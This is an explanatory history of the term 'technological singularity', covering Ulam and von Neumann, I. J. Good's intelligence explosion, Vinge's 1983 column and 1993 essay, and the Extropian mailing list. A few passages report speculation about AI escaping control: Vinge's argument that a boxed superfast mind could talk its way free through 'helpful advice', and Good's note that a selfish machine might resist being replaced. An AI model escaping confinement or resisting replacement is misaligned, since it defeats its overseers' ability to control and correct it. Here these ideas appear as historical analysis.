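# The word "singularity" as a name for engineered, self-improving intelligence: its origin, its spread through early internet forums, and why its originators kept their distance

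## What does "singularity" mean, and what idea does it label?

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which people create an intelligence greater than their own, which then creates still greater ones. People who expect it usually place it within a few decades, and some think it is inevitable. The word comes from mathematics and physics. A 1958 obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann is the earliest known text to apply it to technology. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized it between 1983 and 1993, and the heads of AI companies use it today.

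The meaning of "singularity" has never settled. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe "an event or phase" that will radically change civilisation, a definition broad enough to include the invention of farming. The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses the word only for an infinite change in a finite time, which may never happen. Much of this variation comes from what the word meant before anyone applied it to machines.

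### The mathematical and physical senses

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving normally. The standard example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. A singularity need not involve infinity. The graph of the absolute value of x is a V, and mathematicians count its tip as a singularity too. The function equals zero there, but its slope jumps from −1 to +1 and has no single value at that point.

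Physicists apply the word to black holes. NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* describes two features of a black hole that later writers on technology tend to conflate. The event horizon is the boundary. Nothing that crosses it can escape, not even light, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. The singularity is at the centre, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that matter reaches infinite density.

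The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a singularity as a breakdown in spacetime. On the most widely accepted criterion, some path through spacetime ends, so that a traveller following it could not continue beyond a finite time. Many physicists take a predicted infinity as a sign that the theory has failed at that point, and expect a better theory to replace the infinity with something else.

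A person who says that nobody can see past a certain date is describing an event horizon, whereas a singularity would mean that growth becomes infinite or that the accepted laws stop working. The two ideas are easy to confuse because a black hole has both, but an event hidden from present observers can still obey ordinary laws.

### Why the mathematical word suggests a date

Ordinary compound growth has no singularity. If computer speed doubles every two years, it is about a thousand times higher after 20 years and about a million times higher after 40. But it is still finite in every year, and no year is fundamentally different from the one before.

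If each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the first takes two years, then the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The running total of 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... approaches 4 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

| Doublings so far | Speed relative to the start | Years elapsed, every doubling taking 2 years | Years elapsed, each doubling taking half as long as the last |
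|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 3.999996 |

The formula 4/(4 − t) gives the speeds in the accelerating case, where t is the number of years since the start. This is the function 1/x again, multiplied by four, with the time remaining in place of x. It has no value at t = 4. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, which is why the word seems to imply a specific date when people apply it to technology.

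The halving is not an arbitrary choice. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, and two years of work takes them one year by the outside clock. After the next it takes six months. Chalmers adds a further supposition, that each new machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. Then both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years, and he grants that such a process "would truly deserve the name". (Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and, as Chalmers notes, stopped endorsing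 its argument from hardware trends.)

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews growth models in which a stock of knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X raised to some power φ. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and knowledge is always finite, but if φ is even slightly greater than 1, as in the halving example, where φ = 2, knowledge reaches infinity at a definite future time. Some economists rule out every value above 1 because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg finds this too hasty, since a model can fit the facts well for a long time and fail only near the end, when something it leaves out begins to matter.

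Sandberg collects nine meanings of "technological singularity", and infinite progress is the one he thinks few people, if any, find plausible. He complains that the word has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as "unphysical". Hutter defines the term strictly, but he too expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in the mathematical sense. He adds that present computers are so far below the physical limits that a process which stopped at those limits would still transform the world. Such a process would never become infinite, and nobody could calculate its date by adding up a series.

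### Intelligence that engineers intelligence

The idea that the word came to label, which does not depend on this arithmetic, begins with the claim that people can build or improve a mind by design. Chalmers supports this with the premise that the brain is a machine whose parts follow laws, so that a close enough simulation of it would behave as it does. The next step is that engineering itself takes intelligence, so a capable enough engineered mind can do that work. Each improvement can then lead to another, because a better mind is also better at engineering minds.

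This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses its own intelligence to make itself, or its successor, more intelligent. One can accept the early steps but not the last, since a machine might do competent engineering for decades, as human engineers do, without any runaway. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a modern treatment, divides the loop by whether AI systems write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories that produce the chips. The software loop is the fastest, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory, but Forethought leaves open whether it could sustain an explosion by itself.

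The classic statement is by the British statistician I. J. Good, who developed it over several years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a route. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at much greater expense, one with that of a baby, and, for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate this last machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design something larger and cheaper. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

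Later summaries tend to omit two remarks from the same essay. Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is still a finite speed. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few sentences, and the steps are these:

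1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

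The step from 3 to 4 needs a further argument, because a machine that designs better than humans do might not be able to design a machine better than itself. Chalmers argues that if people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than people are, then it can design something better than the best that people can design, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. This yields a sequence of better machines only if each machine does what it is capable of, and it does not establish how large each improvement will be. Critics of the runaway argument have focused most on the size of those improvements.

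The condition about docility applies only to step 5. Good did not make the explosion depend on it, since a disobedient machine could design better machines just as well as an obedient one, but he did make it a condition for people to safely stop inventing. The condition is also odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control the machine. Chalmers and Sandberg both end their quotation just before it, which makes Good's promise look unconditional. The blog post *Good 1964*, from flyingpenguin, reproduces the whole passage, along with Good's acknowledgement that he had finished a first draft in April 1963. Vinge also kept the condition in his 1993 essay, which The Decoder reproduces as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but he had no faith in it, writing that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits.

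Good urged people to build the machine early, claiming at the start of his paper that human survival depended on it. He called what would follow an "intelligence explosion", not a "singularity". An explosion is violent and quick, but it need not reach infinity. His argument includes no date for the explosion, though he separately guessed that the machine was more likely than not to arrive before the end of the twentieth century. He came closest to the later talk of an unknowable future when he wrote of the machines' own designs, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

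### Four uses of the word

When other writers took up "singularity" for this idea, they attached it to at least four different things.

One meaning of the word is an event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that follows. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, which is the text of his 1993 essay, Vinge says it is fair to "call this event a singularity". His next sentence describes it as "a point where our old models must be discarded", which introduces a second meaning, a limit on what people living before the event can predict. This limit is often called the prediction horizon.

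In a post for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2007) calls this limit the "event horizon" thesis and says it was Vinge's original meaning of "singularity". He gives the example that knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue would move requires playing as well as Deep Blue. (A weaker player could still predict the winner, so the limit may not be total.) He compares the thesis with Good's intelligence explosion and with the view that technological change accelerates along smooth curves. He argues that moderate versions of the three ideas support one another but strong versions conflict. For example, predicting the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both the claim that nobody can foresee that period and the claim that progress would by then be much faster than the trend.

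"The singularity" can also stand for people's conviction that the event is bound to come. This is a much stronger position than the argument for the event requires. Chalmers concludes only that there will be superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, "absent defeaters", and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention among the possible defeaters. Hutter suggests that a singularity may already be unavoidable because societies find it so hard to resist technology and market forces. He compares this to a spaceship near a black hole's event horizon that could escape in principle but lacks the engines. He uses the horizon to mean a point of no return rather than a limit to what observers can see.

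The word can also refer to a movement. In 2012, Hutter described a small community that had formed with the help of the internet, annual Singularity Summits with close to a thousand participants, and a Singularity Institute. Members were called Singularitarians, which at first meant people who believed that a singularity was coming and later meant people who worked to bring it about. In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky complained about readers who picked up none of the actual arguments and concluded that the whole thing was "geek religion".

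A person can leave the movement, come to dislike the word, or deny that the event is inevitable, and still expect it to happen. Saying that somebody "rejected the singularity" therefore means little without specifying whether they rejected the movement, the word, the event, or the claim that it is inevitable.

The movement took shape largely outside universities, in online discussion groups that predated web forums. Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis conceived Usenet in 1979, and it began running in 1980. It was a worldwide discussion system divided by topic into newsgroups. A user posted a message to a newsgroup through a local server, which passed copies to other servers, and anyone whose server carried the newsgroup could read the message and reply. A mailing list, or listserv, emailed every message sent to its address to all subscribers. Lists drew a steadier group than newsgroups did, made up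 of people who had chosen to join and who came to know one another's opinions. Many lists kept public archives, with a name and date on every message.

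## Who first used the word about technology, and what did they mean by it?

### Ulam's report of a conversation

After John von Neumann died in February 1957, the American Mathematical Society asked Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had known him for 25 years, to write about his life and work. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) mentions on its fifth page a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue".

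Ulam wrote nothing more on the subject. He did not date the conversation, name the people who took part (presumably he was one of them), or specify any technology. He put quotation marks around the sentence before the one about the singularity, a remark that the interests of humanity may change and the present curiosities in science may cease, so he did mark von Neumann's own words where he believed he had them. The sentence about the singularity is an unquoted summary from memory, and the word could be von Neumann's or Ulam's.

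The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that no editor added the sentence. On 30 December 1957, Ulam told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that he was sending a hasty first draft and asked what to cut or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he "would not change a word". That draft already contains the sentence in its published wording, although Ulam changed several phrases around it before publication.

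Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. It describes a worse breakdown than the one in 1/x, whose size at least grows steadily as x approaches zero. A function has no such steady tendency near an essential singularity. The standard example is e^(1/x), where x may be any complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part). The function grows without limit as x approaches zero through the positive numbers, but shrinks toward zero as x approaches through the negative numbers. Within any distance of x = 0, however small, it takes values arbitrarily close to every complex number. Taken literally, then, the phrase would mean that nobody could assign history any direction at that point, not that technology becomes infinite. Ulam may have intended nothing so exact, because "essential" is also an ordinary English word.

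A page later he used another mathematical metaphor. Von Neumann knew ancient history in great detail, and Ulam thought that this shaped his view of future events through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a method of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known, and it cannot assign a value at an essential singularity. Ulam did not connect the two passages, but together they suggest a forecaster who extended the past into the future and who suspected that there was a place where this would stop working. (His record was mixed. Ulam found most of his guesses about the Second World War amazingly correct, but after the war von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely almost at once, and it did not come.)

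Ulam's sentence is about the pace of technology as a whole and its effect on how people live, and it does not mention machine minds. Elsewhere in the tribute he describes von Neumann's work on electronic computers, his unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system, but Ulam does not link any of this to the singularity.

### The story that Vinge could not write

Vernor Vinge came to the idea through a difficulty in writing fiction. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", in which a brain gains intelligence from a direct link to computerised data. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once submitted a similar story to *Analog*, and its editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it. The web article *Vinge law* reproduces a 1987 note in which Vinge recalled how Campbell's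 letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Campbell objected that an author can make a character stronger or richer than the author just by saying so, but not more intelligent, because the author has to think of any brilliant plan the character has. *Vinge law* lists some ways to cheat, such as spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, or planting the means of a solution several chapters earlier. These tricks make a character look quick, but they do not supply ideas the author cannot have. Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also suggested waiting until the superman is senile, an option Campbell had not mentioned.

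Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out realistically what technology will do, face this difficulty with settings as well as characters. If people will soon build minds better than their own, those minds will shape everything that comes later, and an author cannot work out what the far future will be like. Vinge liked interstellar empires, but he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that even interplanetary ones now seemed likely to belong to a time after human beings, which was sad because neither he nor his readers were post-human.

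He also felt that ideas were becoming reality sooner. He told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s it was easy to have ideas that would not come true for 20 or 30 years. In 1993 he estimated that an idea took about eighteen months to become commonplace, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

Vinge's remedies all prevented or avoided superhuman intelligence. One was a disaster large enough to set technology back. In his novels *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), he instead supposed that the laws of nature differ between parts of the galaxy and that superhuman intelligence is impossible in some of them. He called this "a magical assumption" in *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed. It let him keep human-sized characters in a large universe.

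This origin explains why Vinge emphasized what people cannot foresee, whereas I. J. Good had emphasized the intelligence explosion itself. It also shows a weakness in Vinge's claim, because a novelist needs particular events, dialogue and motives, and may be unable to write about a future that is still partly predictable.

### From a conference panel to print

Vinge dated his first use of the word to the 1982 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held, according to the association, in Pittsburgh on 18–20 August. He told Lightspeed that he was on a panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan, and remarked that human-level AI would shake the world, but that what came after superhuman AI would be unintelligible. He usually illustrated this by saying that Mark Twain, brought to the present, would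 understand it within a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. He thought it was while he was talking that the situation struck him as a little like a black hole, because only a few kinds of information can get out of one.

The only source for this account is Vinge's memory, roughly 20 to 30 years after the event. But he told it consistently in at least three interviews, and he claimed very little credit. He thought the term was the only thing he said on the panel that made any difference, since the idea of superhuman machines went back at least to the 1950s.

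The word appeared in print five months later, in January 1983, when *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction, ran a column of about 900 words by Vinge. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the column's central passage in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he compared to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole because nobody can see into either. After that, he thought, people would no longer be able to understand the world. He believed the singularity already haunted writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

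Vinge took from the comparison the idea that nobody can see in, which is a property of the event horizon, not of the singularity. The confusion between the two therefore goes back to the first printed use of the word in its modern sense.

Vinge's 1987 note, in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, repeats much of the column's wording but omits the comparison to a black hole. He now described the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", a more modest claim because new models might work where the old ones fail. In the same passage he wrote of "this Technological Singularity", with capitals, and advised writers to creep up to its edge.

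He had already followed that advice in *Marooned in Realtime*, a murder mystery that *Analog* serialised from May to August 1986 and that came out as a book the same year. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* says the characters travel from the near future to the far future in stasis fields, inside which time stands still. They find an Earth that an evolving humanity has long since left, "like an abandoned playground". Vinge thus set the novel after the singularity without showing the event or what humanity became.

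Other writers soon took up the word. The earliest example by someone else in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", published in *Analog* in April 1989. Stiegler had used the word three months earlier in the title of a factual article, "Hypermedia and the Singularity", which the bibliographic site Author Wars lists in the January issue. Stiegler (1990) reprinted both pieces in a paperback collection.

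The story follows a woman through a series of technologies, including headbands, microscopic robots in the body, rejuvenation and eventually immortality. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, writes that each one worries her until she tries it, after which the worry no longer seems to matter. A character explains that the singularity is a time when technology will change so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The printed text credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as though they were two people.

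That explanation does not mention superhuman intelligence. Six years after the *Omni* column, a writer who credited Vinge was already using the word in a sense closer to Ulam's. The plot also conflicts with the idea of a barrier, because the woman reaches the far side in small steps and understands each one as she takes it.

### Which "first" belongs to whom

Von Neumann and Vinge can both be called first, depending on what one is asking about.

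| First use | Earliest evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Singularity" for accelerating technological change | Ulam's draft, reporting an undated conversation | December 1957 |
| The same, in print | Ulam's published tribute | May 1958 |
| "Singularity" for the creation of superhuman intelligence | Vinge's recollection of a conference panel | August 1982 |
| The same, in print | Vinge's column in *Omni* | January 1983 |
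| "Technological Singularity" as a two-word name, in print | Vinge's note to "Bookworm, Run!" | 1987 |
| "Singularity" in Vinge's wake, by another writer | Stiegler's article in *Analog* | January 1989 |

Any of these dates could change if an older text turns up. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* still asks readers for examples from before 1983. It defines the word first as the point at which technological innovation "radically transforms society", then narrows this to machines that outpace human intelligence. Ulam's sentence fits the broad part of the definition and is 25 years older than the dictionary's earliest citation, which fits the narrow part. The two-word name may also have appeared in print before 1987, but the passage the dictionary quotes from *Omni* has only "singularity".

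Vinge does not seem to have taken the word from Ulam. In a 2001 interview with *Locus* magazine, which the dictionary quotes, he recalled looking for precursors when NASA invited him to give a talk in 1992 or 1993, and he mentioned the obituary Ulam wrote as part of that search. If so, Vinge, a novelist trained in mathematics, independently arrived at the same metaphor a generation after the two mathematicians. The coincidence is less surprising because mathematicians use the word all the time. The evidence for independence is again Vinge's own account, and he could have read the obituary earlier and forgotten it.

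Vinge distinguished his notion from von Neumann's. In his 1993 essay he wrote that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argued, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In *Locus* he added that both men expected the situation to become unknowable and disagreed only about the cause.

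The distinction is sound, but Vinge overstated the resemblance. Ulam reported only that human affairs could not continue as they were, not that nobody could know what would replace them. Vinge also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which cannot be established from the sentence he quoted, since it was, as he correctly noted, Ulam's paraphrase.

Later accounts have added errors. The Long Now Foundation's summary (2004) of a talk by the novelist Bruce Sterling quotes von Neumann as describing change that becomes "mind-boggling and beyond social control", words that do not appear in Ulam's text. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the *Omni* column to January 1993, which is ten years too late, as a scan of the page in Danaylov's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (2012) shows. A blog post, *The Technological Singularity*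 (2023), says the 1993 essay is "where the term was first used". *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, by Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), dates Vinge's first use of the two-word phrase to 1988, at least a year late. It also dates von Neumann's use of "singularity" to 1957, the year he died, though Ulam did not give that date.

The confusion between 1983 and 1993 is understandable because the 1983 column was a single magazine page, whereas the 1993 essay was long, free to copy and far more widely read.

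### The 1993 essay

Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30–31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The paper's abstract, in the copy hosted by San Diego State University, predicts that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly after, "the human era will be ended."

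He described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

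Vinge gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence, and an event is generally more likely if it can happen in four ways rather than one. But he also wrote that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware. If hardware stopped improving, all three would become less likely, so they justify less confidence than three independent routes would.

The essay is now mostly associated with AI, but Vinge thought the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to one ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and building it from nothing. He claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. His proposed projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans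 and computers, and interfaces that would let people use a computer without sitting in front of it. He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". As evidence of its power, he cited Usenet, whose "group mind" of users was, in his opinion, all that kept system administrators ahead of the complexity of their own computers.

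He had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he admitted that he could not show this. Humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

Vinge based his dates on the trend in computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had told him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That window, which is still open, covers only the creation of such an intelligence. He expected what followed to come much faster, and spoke of it in terms of "a month or two (or a day or two)". He argued that animals adapt at the speed of natural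 selection, while humans can test possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests at far higher speeds would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals.

Vinge said he had only analogies for what that aftermath would be like, and that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". His best argument for the wall distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. This is Campbell's objection again, since a patient author can imitate a faster mind but no author can imitate a better kind of mind.

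The distinction also limits Vinge's claim. If the first superhuman minds are only the weak kind, merely faster than ours, people might eventually be able to follow their reasoning. The wall he described depends on the strong kind, and he did not show that it would come soon after the weak. He also made substantial predictions about the period he called unknowable. He predicted minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech, and he argued that the ordinary notion of a separate self would not survive this. He considered human extinction possible, and thought there might be worse outcomes, such as a world that kept human-like minds as components for narrow tasks. The most consistent reading is that he believed people could infer a few general features of the period but not the course of events.

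Whether the future is unknowable also depends on who is looking. Vinge told Lightspeed about a friend in robotics who accepted everything except the claim that the future would be unintelligible. The friend said it would be intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", which he intended to do himself. Vinge conceded the point for people who amplify their own minds.

### The argument that nobody can prevent it

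Vinge's boldest claim in the essay is that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that work towards it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought advances in automation bring economic, military and even artistic advantages so compelling that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

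Vinge claimed here that a singularity is certain if it is possible, without offering evidence that it is possible. Later in the essay he dropped the "if" and called the event "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of the possibilities inherent in technology, which is a much stronger claim than he had argued for.

The step from "possible" to "certain" rests on several assumptions that Vinge did not defend. One is that there is always a "someone else". This is plausible when one country bans a technology and its rivals do not. But Vinge chose the case in which all governments are afraid, so each has a reason to watch the others and to stop private laboratories at home. His conclusion then holds only if cheating is easy to hide or the work is cheap enough for a small group to do in secret. He did not discuss inspection, the cost of the equipment or any case in which countries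 had agreed not to pursue a weapon or technique. The only prohibition he mentioned was the fictional ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

He also assumed that the advantage extends to the last step, building a superhuman machine. A company or an army would want each improvement in a machine that serves it. By Vinge's own account, however, a superhuman machine would not serve anyone, so whoever built the first one would not gain a better tool. A competitor who knew exactly which improvement would produce such a machine would have a strong reason to stop just before it. The argument therefore works only if competitors do not know which improvement that is. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge expected that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers, and he imagined one of them protesting that "We were just tweaking some parameters", but he did not connect this to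 the argument.

Vinge also ignored delay and treated a prohibition as changing only who gets there first. Even if no ban can hold forever, one that held for fifty years would matter a great deal to the people alive during those years, and it would put the event well outside his window. His argument further requires competition to last until the event occurs. In *Omni* he had used a nuclear war as the standard way to keep a future intelligible, so he knew of at least one thing that could stop the process, but he did not allow for it in this paragraph of the essay.

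The text exists in two versions. The revised version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), removes the reference to fiction and the mention of customs without replacing them, but keeps the opening sentence and the reasoning.

Vinge used the argument from competition again, against the proposal to build safety rules into a machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous design. This version of the argument is easier to defend, because it requires only that some developers prefer the more capable product. But it still assumes that safety rules make a machine less capable. If a machine that obeyed rules were more useful to its owner, competition would favour the safer design.

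He separately argued that physical confinement would not work. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would experience nearly two years for each minute of theirs, and over years of thinking it could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

He thought human choices still mattered. Even the largest avalanche begins with small things, he wrote, and people were free to set the initial conditions, although they might not know which way to push.

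### What he expected to see, and how he might be wrong

Vinge described signs that would show the singularity was coming. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until the old predictions of "*true* technological unemployment" came true. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would soon become commonplace. People in other creative fields would run into the difficulty that science-fiction writers already had. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He expected critics who denied that machines could think to keep getting good press for some time, because convincing machines would have to wait for hardware more powerful than the brain.

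Vinge also allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all", and he described what that would look like. He granted that the arguments against thinking machines by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were widely respected. He gave more space to a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist on something other than a biological brain, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority believed that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believe, in which case computers might be up to ten billion times too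 weak.

If hardware performance doubles every two years, a thousandfold improvement takes about 20 years and a ten-billion-fold improvement takes only about 66. Counting from 1992, the pessimists' figure would therefore delay human-level hardware until the late 2050s, but it would not rule it out. For such hardware never to arrive, the trend itself would have to end, and Vinge gave a reason it might. Each generation of chips is more complicated to design, and engineers might fail to automate enough of that work to keep up. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, and people would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

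In that case the loop of machines improving machines would never start, and Vinge thought people would probably see the result as a golden age, but also as the end of progress. He took this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted such an end in 1969 and had said that developing an intelligence greater than human was one thing that would prove him wrong.

This passage is hard to reconcile with reading the essay as prophecy, because Vinge gave a range of dates, named the trend he relied on, and said which observation would count against him and roughly when to look for it. He was certain about what people would do if the thing was possible, but he had some doubt about whether it was.

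Vinge printed a notice under the title that let anyone copy, translate and distribute the whole article in any medium, as long as the notice stayed with it. This was unusual for a copyrighted essay, and it meant a reader could post the full text to a newsgroup or mailing list without asking. The notice on the revised text allows only noncommercial copying. Vinge's web page later linked to Belorussian and Punjabi translations he had been told of.

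## How did the word spread through mailing lists and forums?

### The Extropians

Some of the keenest readers of Vinge's essay were the Extropians, a mostly American circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) traces the circle to the University of Southern California. Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student there, renamed himself Max More as a reminder always to improve. In 1988 he founded the magazine *Extropy* with a fellow student who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992.

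The magazine's contents pages, collected in Reboil's *Extropy*, include a long series on neural networks, articles on private law, electronic cash and life extension, and regular reviews of science fiction. Nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines with atomic precision, was a frequent subject. *The Extropian Creed* puts the readership at several thousand subscribers before the magazine moved to the web. The Observer (1995) visited a gathering in a crowded apartment in Culver City, California, and described the Extropians as computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

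These people had practical reasons to end up on the same list. In 1991 most people with email had it through a university or a technology company, so any email list drew heavily on programmers and scientists. Science fiction gave them shared ideas, and nanotechnology seemed to offer a way to realize those ideas, since machines that could rearrange atoms might repair cells, copy a brain or build far faster computers. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Hibbert, Eder and colleagues), which preserves part of the group's list of frequently asked questions, recommends ten books on the basics. They include Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which made nanotechnology famous, and Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*, where a newcomer who worked through the books would have met the singularity in a short story.

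The word suited this audience because it named the point when all their projects would succeed at once. In a lexicon of Extropian terms, More (2001) defines the singularity as a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. He attributes this acceleration to nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. More credits Vinge and keeps his limit on prediction, but omits the creation of superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered essential. Someone who cared only about nanotechnology could therefore use the word in More's sense.

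Hughes suggests that the singularity also appealed to Extropians politically. Most were libertarians who saw the state as a threat to their plans for themselves, and the singularity, he writes, "does not require any specific collective action". In a poll of list members in early 2002, 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, more than 80 per cent were male, and more than half were under 30. The poll was taken eleven years after the list began and counted only those who chose to answer, so it is weak evidence about the early members.

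### What survives from before 1996

Reboil lists roughly 175 titles for issues 2 to 17 of *Extropy*, and two of them contain the word. Issue 11 has an article on wormholes subtitled "A Post-Singularity Phase Change", and issue 13 has an interview about "Souls, Cyberspace, Sins, & Singularity". Neither title explains the term, which suggests the editors expected readers to know it. More's lexicon is probably evidence from the same period. He wrote in 2001 that he had first compiled it almost ten years earlier and last properly updated it in 1994, although he had just given it another quick edit.

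By 1994, talk of the singularity was familiar enough to make fun of. That spring, the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, as quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described an "illness" whose sufferers talk excitedly about the singularity and dismiss genetic engineering as obsolete.

Most of the conversations are lost. In August 1996 More told a member who asked for an archive that none existed for the list's first five years, and that a public web archive had started a couple of weeks earlier. In 1999 another member explained that the early list had admitted only paying members and forbidden them to copy messages to anyone else. Yudkowsky (1999), who had assumed that the list began in 1996, replied in capital letters that people mourned the Library of Alexandria while this loss was happening in their own backyard.

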